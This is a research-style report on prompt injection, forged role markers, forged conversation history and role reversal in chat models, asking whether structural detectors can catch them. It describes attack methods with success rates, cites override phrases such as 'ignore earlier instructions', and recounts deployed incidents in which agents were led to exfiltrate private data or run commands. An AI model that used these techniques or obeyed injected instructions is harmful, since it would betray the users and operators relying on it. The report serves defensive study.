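# Prompt injection and role reversal in chat models: can they be detected from structure alone?

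## How a chat becomes one stream of text, and what a detector can see

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts an instruction into text that the model should treat as data, such as a web page or an email, or as a low-priority request, and the model follows the instruction. The risk is greatest for agents, which are models connected to tools that send email, move money or run code.

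These attacks are possible because a chat model receives everything as one stream of text, with markers showing who is speaking. An attacker can hide instructions in that stream, imitate the markers, rewrite earlier turns, or get the user and the assistant to swap roles. Many detectors search the messages for suspicious wording. A structural detector would ignore the wording and use only the structure of the conversation: who sent each message, the order and length of the messages, and what the agent did next. How well that can work depends first on what the model receives and what the surrounding software records.

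### From a list of messages to one stream

A language model continues a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words that each have a number. A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role that labels its source. The usual roles are system (standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (output from a search engine or other program the model called). Some companies add a developer role for the builder of the application. A fixed set of rules, called the chat template, turns the list into a single token sequence.

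OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025) documents the template of the company's gpt-oss models and includes a worked example about the weather. The table shows a simplified version of that example, without the tool definitions, the model's reasoning and some header details. The numbers are the markers' token IDs.

| Message in the list | What the template writes into the stream |
|---|---|
| System: the model's identity and today's date | opening marker (200006), the word "system", end-of-header marker (200008), the text, closing marker (200007) |
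| Developer: an instruction to use a friendly tone | opening marker, "developer", end-of-header marker, the text, closing marker |
| User: a question about the weather in San Francisco | opening marker, "user", end-of-header marker, the text, closing marker |
| Assistant: a call to the weather tool | opening marker, "assistant" and the tool's name as addressee, end-of-header marker, the city, tool-call marker (200012) |
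| Tool: sunny, 20 degrees | opening marker, the tool's name in place of a role word, end-of-header marker, the data, closing marker |
| None yet | opening marker, "assistant" |

In the real stream, these rows run together without a break. The last row is the start of an assistant message, which the model continues to produce its reply. The model receives only this stream, so anyone who edits it changes the model's record of the conversation. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) point out in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that if an application deletes a turn, that exchange never happened as far as the model is concerned.

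The markers are special tokens, which are reserved numbers that typed text cannot produce when the system is built correctly. *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3 model, where the genuine marker for an assistant turn is one token, number 32001. When a user types the same characters and the system handles them properly, they become six ordinary tokens. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026) shows the same for GPT-4o, where the genuine opening of a system message takes three tokens and a typed copy takes thirteen. The word "system" is token 17360 in both versions, and only the markers around it differ.

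This works because the software splits each message's text into tokens before adding the markers. According to Willison, many implementations got this wrong and treated typed markers as real ones. *Little Bobby* (Carlini, 2023) describes a harmless case. Carlini asked GPT-4 about a tokenizer and got an answer about obesity because an end-of-text marker in the conversation took effect as a control token.

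The serving software always has the true role of every message, because it assigned the roles before the stream existed. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, states that the application sets the role and the model does not generate it. In principle, the model could recover the role from the stream. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that it need only find the latest special token and read the role word that follows, which a two-layer network can do. In practice, models do not do this reliably, and they also rely on writing style and imitation markers. The resulting error, in which a model treats text as coming from the wrong role, is called role confusion.

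Even a correct role doesn't establish who wrote the text. A user who pastes in a stranger's email sends it under the user role. The *Model Spec* also lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. To determine who wrote a piece of text, the software needs provenance, a trusted record of where the text came from and under which role it entered.

### The instruction hierarchy and the attacks on it

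A message's role indicates its rank as well as its source. The instruction hierarchy is a policy, learned in training, that a model uses to decide between conflicting instructions. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026) gives OpenAI's order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user and tool, and defines the policy exactly. The set B starts as all possible replies, and the roles are considered from highest to lowest. For each role, C is the set of replies that its instructions allow. If B and C overlap, the replies they share become the new B; otherwise, that role's instructions are ignored. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply satisfies both, so the user's request is ignored and the model should refuse. A request for an answer in French would still apply, because it doesn't conflict with any higher-ranked instruction.

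The software does not enforce any of this. Guo and colleagues trained the ranking by reinforcement learning, in which a second model repeatedly generated lower-ranked messages meant to break the rule and a short program scored the replies. GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) later found that the training sets of OpenAI and NVIDIA lacked one type of conflict entirely. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models and found that how well the training works also varies by model family.

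The gpt-oss documentation ranks the assistant's own earlier text above tool output, while the *Model Spec* gives neither any authority by default. This difference matters for attacks that present text as the assistant's when it didn't write it.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, define prompt injection by dividing what the model receives into a system prompt, a user message and data. The model should follow the first two and only process the third. In direct injection, the attacker writes the user message. For example, a translation service is instructed to translate everything into French, but someone asks for a limerick and the model writes one. In indirect injection, the attacker's text arrives in the data. For example, a recipe page contains a line asking for a pirate joke, and an assistant summarising the page for an unsuspecting user adds the joke. Jailbreaks overlap with prompt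 injection but differ in that they target the model's safety training and need no system prompt or user instruction to override.

Role spoofing makes text from one role look as if it came from another, by imitating the markers, the style or both. For example, the text of a weather page might include what looks like the start of a new user message asking for Fahrenheit, and the model switches units as though the user had asked. Edelman and colleagues observe that such an attack exploits the hierarchy instead of trying to bypass it. Even a model that always ranked users above tools would comply, because it would treat the tool's text as the user's. Better training on conflicts between roles therefore does not by itself remove the problem.

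Forged history consists of earlier turns that someone altered or invented before the application sent them to the model. For example, an application could insert an assistant turn in which the model seems to agree to answer in rhyme, and the model may then keep rhyming. Much editing of this kind is legitimate. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation shows developers how to write the start of a reply themselves so that the model completes it in the right format. ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long. The gpt-oss documentation tells developers to drop the model's old reasoning once it has given a final answer, and to replace the marker that ended the reply. A check that flagged every difference between the stored history and the model's original output would therefore raise many false alarms.

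Role reversal is a swap of the user's and the assistant's roles, and it can happen without an attacker. Hugging Face warns that if an application leaves out the last row of the table above, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Ye and colleagues describe a related failure in Anthropic's model Claude, which sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and in later turns treats that text as if the user had written it. An agent that needs the user's permission before it acts would then, in effect, be approving its own request. An attacker can also exploit role reversal by getting the model to mistake the attacker's text for its own earlier words.

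Much of the testing of indirect injection uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a suite in which an agent does simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data it reads. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. The office setting has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 of the 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts over 900 combinations. An attack succeeds if the simulated world ends up in the state the attacker wanted, such as with money transferred or an email sent. Ordinary code checks this, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language model acting as judge. The suite also measures how many user tasks the agent completes with and without attacks, which shows whether a defence blocks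 attacks by blocking useful work. Its standard attacks sit in tool output, so a good score is little evidence that a defence works against forged history or role reversal.

### What a detector may read

Detectors differ in how much of a conversation they take in. From least to most revealing, the inputs are:

1. Records: role labels and their order, the source of each message, and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes completely if one letter changes. Comparing two hashes tells the detector whether an assistant turn is still the one the model produced.
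2. Logs: which tools the agent called and in what sequence, the length of each message, the time between them. A strict version includes the fact that the agent called the payment tool and omits the payee.
3. The path of the conversation in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, usually so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A conversation then becomes a series of points, and the detector looks at how the series moves.
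4. Activations, the numbers inside the chat model itself as it processes the stream. A probe, a small classifier trained on them, can estimate which role the model attributes to a passage, and the detector can compare that estimate with the role on record. This requires access to the model's internals.
5. The text itself, which a classifier or a second language model reads in full.

Only the first two are strictly content-free. Embeddings and activations are computed from the text, even if the detector never stores any of it. A detector that keeps only the distance between successive embeddings still measures how much the meaning changed. Hashes are also computed from the text, but similar texts have unrelated hashes, so comparing them shows only whether two texts are identical. Structure isn't perfectly private either, because a tool's name can reveal what a conversation is about.

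With a content-free detector, a company could monitor medical or legal conversations without reading them. Comparing hashes or counting tool calls also takes far less computing than running a second model over every message. The detector should work equally well in Finnish and English, and on tax returns and poetry, although typical lengths and tool sequences will vary with the task.

For security, the most important reason to use structure is that rewording a message doesn't change its source or its place in the conversation. Ye and colleagues contrast two ways a model can withstand an injection. It can recognise a familiar attack, or it can register that the command sits in a role with no authority to give one. The first fails when the attacker rephrases. They cite tests in which leading models of late 2025 scored almost perfectly on fixed sets of attacks, while human attackers who could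 adapt succeeded against them nearly every time. Listing every phrasing is impossible, because there are about 10^250 possible 50-token texts, according to Damianakis and Psounis. But an email with a hidden instruction can also have the same role, the same place and nearly the same length as a harmless one, and then a detector that sees only structure can't tell them apart until the agent acts.

### How to score a detector

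Most detectors give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. For example, three attacks might score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless conversations 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags two of the three attacks, a true-positive rate of 67%. It also flags one of the four harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes the false positive, but the detector then catches only one attack.

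AUROC sums up performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The example has twelve pairs of one attack and one harmless conversation, and the attack scores higher in ten of them, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose that of 100 harmless conversations, 95 score below every attack and 5 score above every attack. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch a single attack also flags 5% of harmless traffic. Where attacks are rare, nearly all the alarms would be false. When a study reports the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, that number is more useful than the AUROC.

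## Attack experiments: forged roles, forged history and role reversal

Attack experiments differ in which part of the conversation they falsify. Some forge role markers inside a single message, some invent or alter earlier turns, and a few swap the user's and the assistant's markers. The difference matters for detection because when an attacker plants forged markers in a tool result, the software's records still show the correct role, and only the model misidentifies it.

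Edelman and colleagues trace the warning about forged markers to OpenAI's 2023 documentation of its chat format. Jailbreak studies from 2024 used forged or altered markers to get around safety training. More recent experiments add controls that show how much of the effect comes from the markers.

### Forged role markers

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2026) compared the same injection with and without forged role markers. The attacker could change only what a tool returned and didn't know the user's request. In the plain version, the tool output contained an order to ignore earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's request. The forged version used the same words but put imitation system markers around the order and imitation user markers around the request.

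In two further versions, GPT-4.1 wrote a seven-turn dialogue for each attack, in which a user gives innocent-sounding reasons for the request and the assistant agrees to it. One version labelled the speakers in ordinary words and the other used imitation markers. The table gives average success rates for six open-weight models on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, a second suite of agent tasks.

| What the tool output contains | AgentDojo | InjecAgent |
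|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 5.2% | 15.1% |
| Same instruction in forged markers | 32.1% | 45.9% |
| Invented dialogue, speakers named in ordinary words | 20.0% | 7.7% |
| Invented dialogue in forged markers | 39.0% | 52.3% |

On AgentDojo, the markers alone raised the attack success rate from 5.18% to 32.05%. The dialogue also helped without markers, so part of its effect comes from persuasion rather than structure. On InjecAgent, the dialogue without markers did worse than the plain instruction, but adding markers made it the most successful version.

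The attack's effect varied widely across models. On AgentDojo, attack success rose from 0.3% to 51.4% against gpt-oss-120b, and from 1.0% to 17.2% against Llama 4 Maverick. On InjecAgent, success against Grok-2 barely changed, from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because Grok-2's template puts only a light separator between roles, so an imitation of it carries little authority. They also report the attack works with markers copied from another model's template, and with altered markers that a rule-based filter would miss.

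Forged markers are most dangerous when the serving software parses them as genuine special tokens. Edelman and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhan and colleagues on four open models, in which the attack was weaker without genuine tokens. Edelman and colleagues ruled out this parsing error in their own tests, so the model could have distinguished the real boundaries from the forged ones.

They also addressed a problem in how attack studies count success. An attack can fail because the model detects that the request didn't come from the user, or because the model would refuse it from anyone. Some of AgentDojo's attacker goals are plainly malicious, such as emailing a security code to a stranger and then deleting the outgoing message. A model that refuses such tasks gets a low attack success rate even if it can't distinguish forged user messages from real ones.

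Edelman and colleagues therefore tested each attacker goal in two ways. In the control, the real user asked for it after the agent had finished the original task. In the attack, the same request appeared in a tool result, inside forged markers that made it look as if the agent had already answered and the user had then written again. Dividing the attack success rate by the control success rate cancels out the model's general tendency to do the task and shows how often a forged user request succeeds relative to a real one. The table shows the results for over a hundred random pairs of tasks per model, all from AgentDojo's office setting.

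| Model | Real user asks | Forged user asks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 5's results show why the ratio is useful. The model complied just as rarely when the real user asked, so its attack success rate of below 30% isn't evidence of resistance. The ratio's excess over 100% is within the margin of error and doesn't mean that the model complies more often with attackers than with users.

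A simpler test used no malicious goals. The agent handled bank accounts, documents, calendars, email or climate control, and the experimenters drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of everyday requests. Without an attack, every model made the right tool call more than 95% of the time. Under attack, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the attacker's task more than 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 72.5% of the time, but its ratio on AgentDojo was 96.3%, so the lower figure isn't evidence of general resistance.

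These results assume that the attacker's characters reach the model unchanged, but many applications escape tool output, which means they encode line breaks, quotation marks and similar characters so that these can't act as formatting. AgentDojo does this by default with the YAML data format. With that default, the attack still reached a ratio of 86.6% against GPT-5.4 but did not succeed against Claude Opus 5. When Edelman and colleagues switched to JSON, another common format, and escaped the attacker's line breaks and quotation marks, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Opus 5's resistance therefore depended on the data format, and escaping alone is not a dependable defence.

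They also found that AgentDojo's own test software is vulnerable to injection. For over 60% of task pairs across the suite, they could build an attack that succeeded before the agent had done anything. They left these attacks out of their results, but such a success is not evidence of how the model behaves.

### Would the model have obeyed anyway?

An experiment with forged markers needs a control with the same wording and no markers. Without that control, a ratio near 100% doesn't prove that the model mistook the source of the request, because a model that obeyed every instruction in tool output would score 100% with or without the markers.

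Fisher, who runs a one-person alignment company, describes such a test on the forum LessWrong. It covered 42 models and just over 5,000 injection attempts. In the basic version, an agent looks up the weather, and the result contains an instruction to reply with a meaningless code word. Fisher wrapped the instruction in six kinds of imitation markers and compared the results with an unmarked control.

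Forged role markers made Claude Opus 5 more likely to comply with the instruction. It ignored the instruction in all six control trials, but complied in two of six trials with generic forged tags and in five of six with an imitation of Llama 3's markers. When the instruction arrived in a genuine user turn, the model complied every time.

The largest model in the test, mistral-large-3 with 675 billion parameters, complied with all six forged formats and with the control. The attacker didn't need to forge anything, because the model already followed instructions in tool output. A defence that only corrected role confusion would therefore do little to protect it. Mistral-large-3 failed 80 of 90 trials overall, while Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, resisted all 90 attempts.

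Compliance also depended heavily on what the instruction asked for. With an equally calm tone, models complied in 85 of 96 trials when they could add the code word to a normal answer, but in only 33 of 96 when the code word had to replace the answer. In a more realistic version, models acted as support agents with a working refund tool and read a ticket that contained an instruction to refund $500. They issued the refund in 34 of 144 trials, and 12 of the 16 models tested did so at least once.

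With six trials per model and condition, the results for single models are rough. Two successes out of six against none could easily be chance, though five against none is harder to explain that way. Some models also identified the test. The 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 labelled the text a prompt injection in 62 of 86 trials and complied in 39 of those. Its written reasoning included guesses that the grader wanted compliance. Its compliance in those 39 trials wasn't role confusion, because it had correctly identified the source of the text.

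### Forged dialogue and altered history

An attacker who is also the user can forge the model's side of the conversation. *Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this for jailbreaks and describes two methods. Through an API, the attacker can submit invented assistant messages directly. A chat website doesn't allow this, so the attacker types one long message containing imitation turn markers, and the model reads it as several turns.

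Meng and colleagues built two kinds of false history. In the first, the invented assistant turn has already begun to comply with a harmful request, and the next user turn asks the model to continue. This exploits a weakness of safety training, which often affects only the first few words of a reply. The second presents the request as a word-substitution exercise, so that the harmful answer comes later in the conversation. They found that models give a higher probability to a harmful answer when other text separates it from the request.

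After ten queries per request, the attack succeeded on 89% of a standard set of harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B and 82% against GPT-4o. If the ten attempts were independent, a 20% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 89%. The attack also got past five defences, with average pass rates of 93% for the first kind of history and 82% for the second.

On a website, the attack depends on knowing the chat template, so a defender could keep the template secret or change it. But when Meng and colleagues retrained a small Gemma 2 model on 10,000 examples in Llama 3's template, its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 41.2 to 28.8. Companies that build on an open model therefore tend to keep its published template, and an attacker can identify it by sending test messages that combine two candidate templates.

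The two routes leave different traces. On the website, the stored record correctly shows one user message, perhaps an unusually long one. Through the programming interface, the forged turn is a properly labelled assistant message in the expected place. It can't be detected from the list of roles, only by comparison with a copy or hash of the model's actual output.

*Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) describes a test of the second kind, in which someone alters a stored answer during the conversation. At the fifth turn, the experimenter replaces the model's stored fourth answer with an argument that one plus one equals one. The user then treats this claim as something the model said. Later questions cover what the conversation has established, how certain the model is, and whether it originally wrote the argument. The last question directly tests whether the model accepts forged words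 as its own. Ye and colleagues produced a related error without changing the history. They placed invented reasoning in a user message or tool result, and models treated it as their own thoughts.

### Swapping the user's and the assistant's markers

*Separator Injection Attack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring role reversal. A normal prompt has a user marker before the question and an assistant marker after it, where the reply begins. Li, Wang and colleagues tried all four combinations of the two markers, including a full swap, and a version with no markers. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on eight sets of classification and multiple-choice questions.

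All four models were most accurate with the normal arrangement of role markers. On multiple-choice questions, Llama 3's accuracy differed by 24.5 percentage points between the best and worst arrangements. The marker after the question mattered more than the one before it, so labelling the question as the assistant's did less harm than asking the model to reply as the user.

When the second marker called for a user's turn, the models only partly took on that role, which Li and colleagues call "incomplete role-flipping". In their example, Llama 2 had to decide whether a text message was spam. It first wrote, as a user might, that it wasn't sure and would like help, then answered itself as a cheerful assistant and gave a verdict. Qwen2 showed a milder form on one set of science questions, where it repeated the label "Assistant" after its answer about 15% of the time.

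In a second experiment, the researchers put two questions in one prompt and measured which one the models answered, on a scale from +1 (only the first) to −1 (only the last). The average was +0.25 when one question directly followed the other. It fell to −0.91 when an extra user marker separated them, meaning the models almost always ignored the first question. This helps an attacker, whose text usually comes after the user's.

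Li and colleagues turned this effect into an attack. The simplest version puts a user marker in front of the attacker's instruction. Another version first adds a fake assistant reply containing the output the attacker wants, so that the model appears to have complied once before. This version worked best at making models print the attacker's text. Across tasks and models, the markers raised the success rate of hand-written injections by an average of 18.2 percentage points.

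A filter that deletes the exact markers removes this gain, but an attacker can keep part of it by breaking up the markers with extra characters so that the filter no longer matches them. On Llama 3, the success rate for dangerous commands was 58% with intact markers, 38% to 44% with broken markers and 19% with no markers. For extracting the system prompt, the rates were 86%, 15% to 22% and 1%. Li and colleagues describe the loss from breaking the markers as slight, which doesn't fit the figures for extracting the system prompt.

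No published study seems to have measured how often current models reverse roles, taking an attacker's words for their own or their own words for the user's. The large comparison by Laddha and colleagues covers instructions from five sources, but not from the assistant's own earlier turns. Edelman and colleagues measured how well a tool result passes for a user, which is a different confusion. The invented dialogues in *ChatInject* come closer to testing role reversal, because they include an assistant turn that agrees to the attacker's request. On AgentDojo, replacing the single forged instruction with such a dialogue raised the attack's success rate against gpt-oss-120b from 51.4% to 55.5%, but lowered it against Kimi-K2 from 29.3% to 13.9%. The dialogues also add persuasion, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the false agreement.

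### How much of the attack space is structural?

PIAtlas, a taxonomy by Damianakis and Psounis, sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text. Each of its six classes corresponds to something the attacker can change while keeping the underlying request the same. Imitation markers and invented turns are classed as structural spoofing.

They applied the taxonomy to 4,663 attack templates from thirteen public benchmarks and to a sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a defended email assistant and could adapt to its defences. A language model assigned the labels, and the first author independently labelled 300 templates. Their labels matched on 98.7% of decisions about structural spoofing. A template can belong to several classes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

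| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier ones | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, for example with a false role marker | 35.3% | 75.6% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, for example a claim to be the boss | 29.5% | 66.6% |
| Scenario framing | The situation, for example a fictional world | 13.6% | 4.3% |
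| Output coercion | The form of the reply, for example a ban on refusing | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is, for example with a cipher | 5.4% | 68.7% |

Attackers in the competition, who faced a live defence, used structural spoofing about twice as often as the benchmarks do. About a quarter of the competition templates and almost two thirds of the benchmark templates contain no structural spoofing, so even a perfect defence against forged structure would not stop them. Five of thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026 used structural spoofing, and a sixth did so in a documented variant.

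Structural spoofing is also a much wider class than forged roles, and includes false section dividers, instructions disguised as data fields and counterfeit error messages. Of AgentDojo's 36 labelled templates, 94% count as structural spoofing, but in the example that Damianakis and Psounis print, the attacker forges no role marker and instead puts the message inside an information tag and claims in ordinary prose to be the user. The share of attacks that imitate a change of speaker must therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

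Damianakis and Psounis stress that these percentages describe datasets, not the attacks people meet in practice. One benchmark supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates. Success rates depend just as heavily on who chose the cases. Only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject entries achieved their goal, while Edelman and colleagues exceeded 95% with an attack they had carefully designed for undefended agents. Both results show that attackers can fool models, but not how likely an ordinary user's agent is to be fooled. Success rates also don't show whether a detector would have caught the attack in time.

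## What has been found in deployed systems

In some deployed products, an outsider can falsify the structure of the conversation, for example by submitting a message under the wrong role. A structural check can stop such a message before the model reads it. In other products, every message has its correct role and the attack is entirely in the text, so there is little structural evidence of it until the agent acts.

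### Chatbots that take the history from the browser

In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made components that connect a website to a commercial model. In a web archive from August 2024, they found traces of the plugins on 10,417 sites, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. In a spot check of 200 sites, 125 had a chatbot that answered.

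Eight of the plugins, used on about 8,000 of the sites, store the conversation in the visitor's browser, which sends all or part of the history back with each new message. None of the eight checked whether that history was genuine, so a visitor could edit the request to change the chatbot's earlier replies or add ones it never gave. Seven of the eight also accepted invented system messages, which the model received alongside the site's real ones.

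Here the software itself labels text the visitor made up as a system message, so even a model that identified roles perfectly would treat it as genuine. In an attack with imitation markers, the software labels the role correctly, but the model misidentifies it.

To test the flaw, Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the chatbot's system prompt on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged assistant message on 55%. The forged messages also contained instructions that the plain request lacked, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the role from the effect of the wording.

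A laboratory simulation of a water-bottle shop compared the same instructions sent in an ordinary user message and under a forged role. The table shows success rates for five OpenAI models whose system prompt included an instruction to refuse unrelated tasks. Each rate is based on 50 trials.

| Attacker's goal | User message | Forged assistant message | Forged system message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 0% | 26% | 60% |
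| Write unrelated program code | 0% | 22% | 62% |
| Send staff a notification with the attacker's link | 0% | 34% | 40% |

Kaya and colleagues report that forging the conversation history made attacks three to eight times as effective across their experiments, but not every model showed this gain. With the same system prompt, three Gemini models sent the attacker's notification in all 30 trials even when the instruction came in an ordinary user message, so protecting the history would not have helped them.

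The server can block part of this attack with a simple rule that rejects any system message from a visitor's browser, since the browser has no reason to send one. Forged assistant messages carry the same label as genuine ones, so the server can detect them only by keeping its own copy of the conversation or attaching a cryptographic signature to each reply. The most popular plugin, which accounted for about half of the affected sites, had moved its history to the server by December 2024. The second most popular still accepts altered histories because some customers' workflows depend on editing messages, but it now logs a warning when it detects a forgery.

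The same kind of flaw can affect a user's click. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that Anthropic's Claude for Chrome waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but didn't check that the click was real. Another browser extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's email and calendar. Checking where a click came from doesn't require reading messages.

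### Refusing a prefilled reply

Prefill lets a caller write the beginning of the model's reply, which the model then continues. Developers use it to control format, for example by supplying an opening bracket so that the model produces structured data. Anthropic once recommended it in the guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. An attacker can use it to begin the reply as if the model had agreed to a harmful request, and so get past safety training that acts mostly on a reply's first words.

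TrendAI's *Sockpuppeting*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes a test of this attack on 11 models and gives results for ten. The test included 420 attempts per model to obtain malicious code or the system prompt.

| Model and route | Prefill accepted? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Google | Yes | 15.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Google | Yes | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, self-hosted | Yes | 3.3% |
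| Gemma 3 4B, self-hosted | Yes | 3.1% |
| GPT-4o, Microsoft Azure | Yes | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-instruct, self-hosted | Yes | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Microsoft Azure | Yes | 0.5% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus, Google | No | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Amazon Bedrock | No | 0% |

The three zeros result from the interface and are not evidence about the models, which never received the requests. TrendAI cites an earlier study in which a prefill attack succeeded against the same Llama model 77% of the time. For the other seven models, the effect of the prefill itself is unclear because the results include no control without it. Many of the attempts also used a false persona or disguised the request as a formatting exercise.

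The interface checks only the role of the last message and returns an error if it is "assistant", so rewording or translating the prefill makes no difference. But the check doesn't distinguish attacks from harmless uses, because a developer's opening bracket and an attacker's false agreement both appear in a final assistant message. It works because the provider removed prefilling altogether and offered other ways to control format.

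Anthropic has refused prefill since Claude 4.6, and its *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* confirms this for those two models. TrendAI lists OpenAI's own interface and Amazon Bedrock as refusing it too. Google's cloud service accepts it for Gemini but refuses it for Claude Opus, and Microsoft's Azure accepts it for OpenAI's models. Ollama, vLLM and TGI, three popular programs for self-hosting open models, don't check for it by default. Whether a model is protected can therefore depend on which provider serves it.

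The refusals broke some harmless software. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a customer of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained in June 2026 that more than 70% of requests failed with this error. Another forum report, *Bug*, describes sessions that ran normally for several turns and then crashed, apparently because the tool had built a history that ended with an assistant message. Agno's agent framework now adds a user message to such histories automatically, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026). The model then starts a new reply instead of continuing the old one, but the supplied assistant text stays in the conversation. The refusal applies only when the last message is an assistant message, so a forged assistant turn earlier in the history passes.

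Anthropic has begun checking whether earlier turns have been changed. Claude Fable 5.1 returns its reasoning in signed blocks, each valid only with the system prompt, tool list and history that came before it. If an application edits an earlier turn and sends the block back, the API returns an error. Anthropic enforces this for accounts created since August 31, 2026, and plans to extend it to all accounts on future models. The check doesn't fully prevent forged history, because a caller can remove the reasoning blocks and send the altered conversation without them. Anthropic suggests removing the blocks as a way to recover from the error.

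### Incidents in which every label was correct

In 2025, researchers showed that a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites the case as one of several demonstrations on deployed products. The attacker did not forge a role, and the email appeared where emails normally do, so a check of the message list would have found nothing out of place. A record of sources could have shown that the email came from outside the company and that the same conversation contained internal data, but that combination is routine for an office assistant.

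Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on agents that use the official AI connector from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user has one public and one private repository (a project's store of code) and gives an agent access to both. The attacker posts an issue, normally a bug report or suggestion, in the public repository and hides an instruction in it. When the agent reads the issue, the instruction leads it to collect information from the private repository and publish it in a proposed change to the public one. This too was a demonstration. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the attack needed no bug in the connector, because the agent was acting with the user's access rights.

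Here, a log of actions would have shown an agent reading text from a stranger, then reading private data, then writing to a public place. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Software can detect this combination from the list of tools and the visibility of each repository, without reading the issue. It can't determine whether the user wanted the transfer, because a developer who asks an agent to write public documentation for private code produces much the same sequence of actions.

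One remedy is for the user to approve each action, but the researchers told DevClass they suspected many people choose "always allow" (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*). GitHub (2025) later began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for passwords and access keys. This content check would miss private information that doesn't look like a credential.

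In 2026, an attacker used prompt injection to compromise Cline, an AI coding tool that used Claude to sort incoming issues on its GitHub page. According to Willison's *6th March 2026* (2026), the sorting software ran whenever anyone opened an issue, pasted the issue's title into Claude's instructions, and allowed Claude to run commands. A stranger could therefore run commands by writing them into a title. The researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on February 9. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that an unknown attacker exploited it eight days later and released an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a second AI agent on users' machines. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to the title of one issue. The release stayed up for about eight hours, and *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000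 Developer Machines* (2026) gives a figure of roughly 4,000 downloads.

Cline's case falls between the two groups. The attacker used a normal channel and forged nothing, but Cline's own software pasted the attacker's text into its instructions with no boundary between them. The role labels therefore marked the whole prompt as one message from the application, and only a provenance record made before the text was pasted in could have shown that part of it came from outside. The action log would have helped less than in the GitHub demonstration. The same tool runs both harmless and harmful commands, so a log of tool names without their arguments would show the bot using a permitted tool. A configuration review could have found the danger before any attack, since anyone on the internet could trigger an agent that ran commands.

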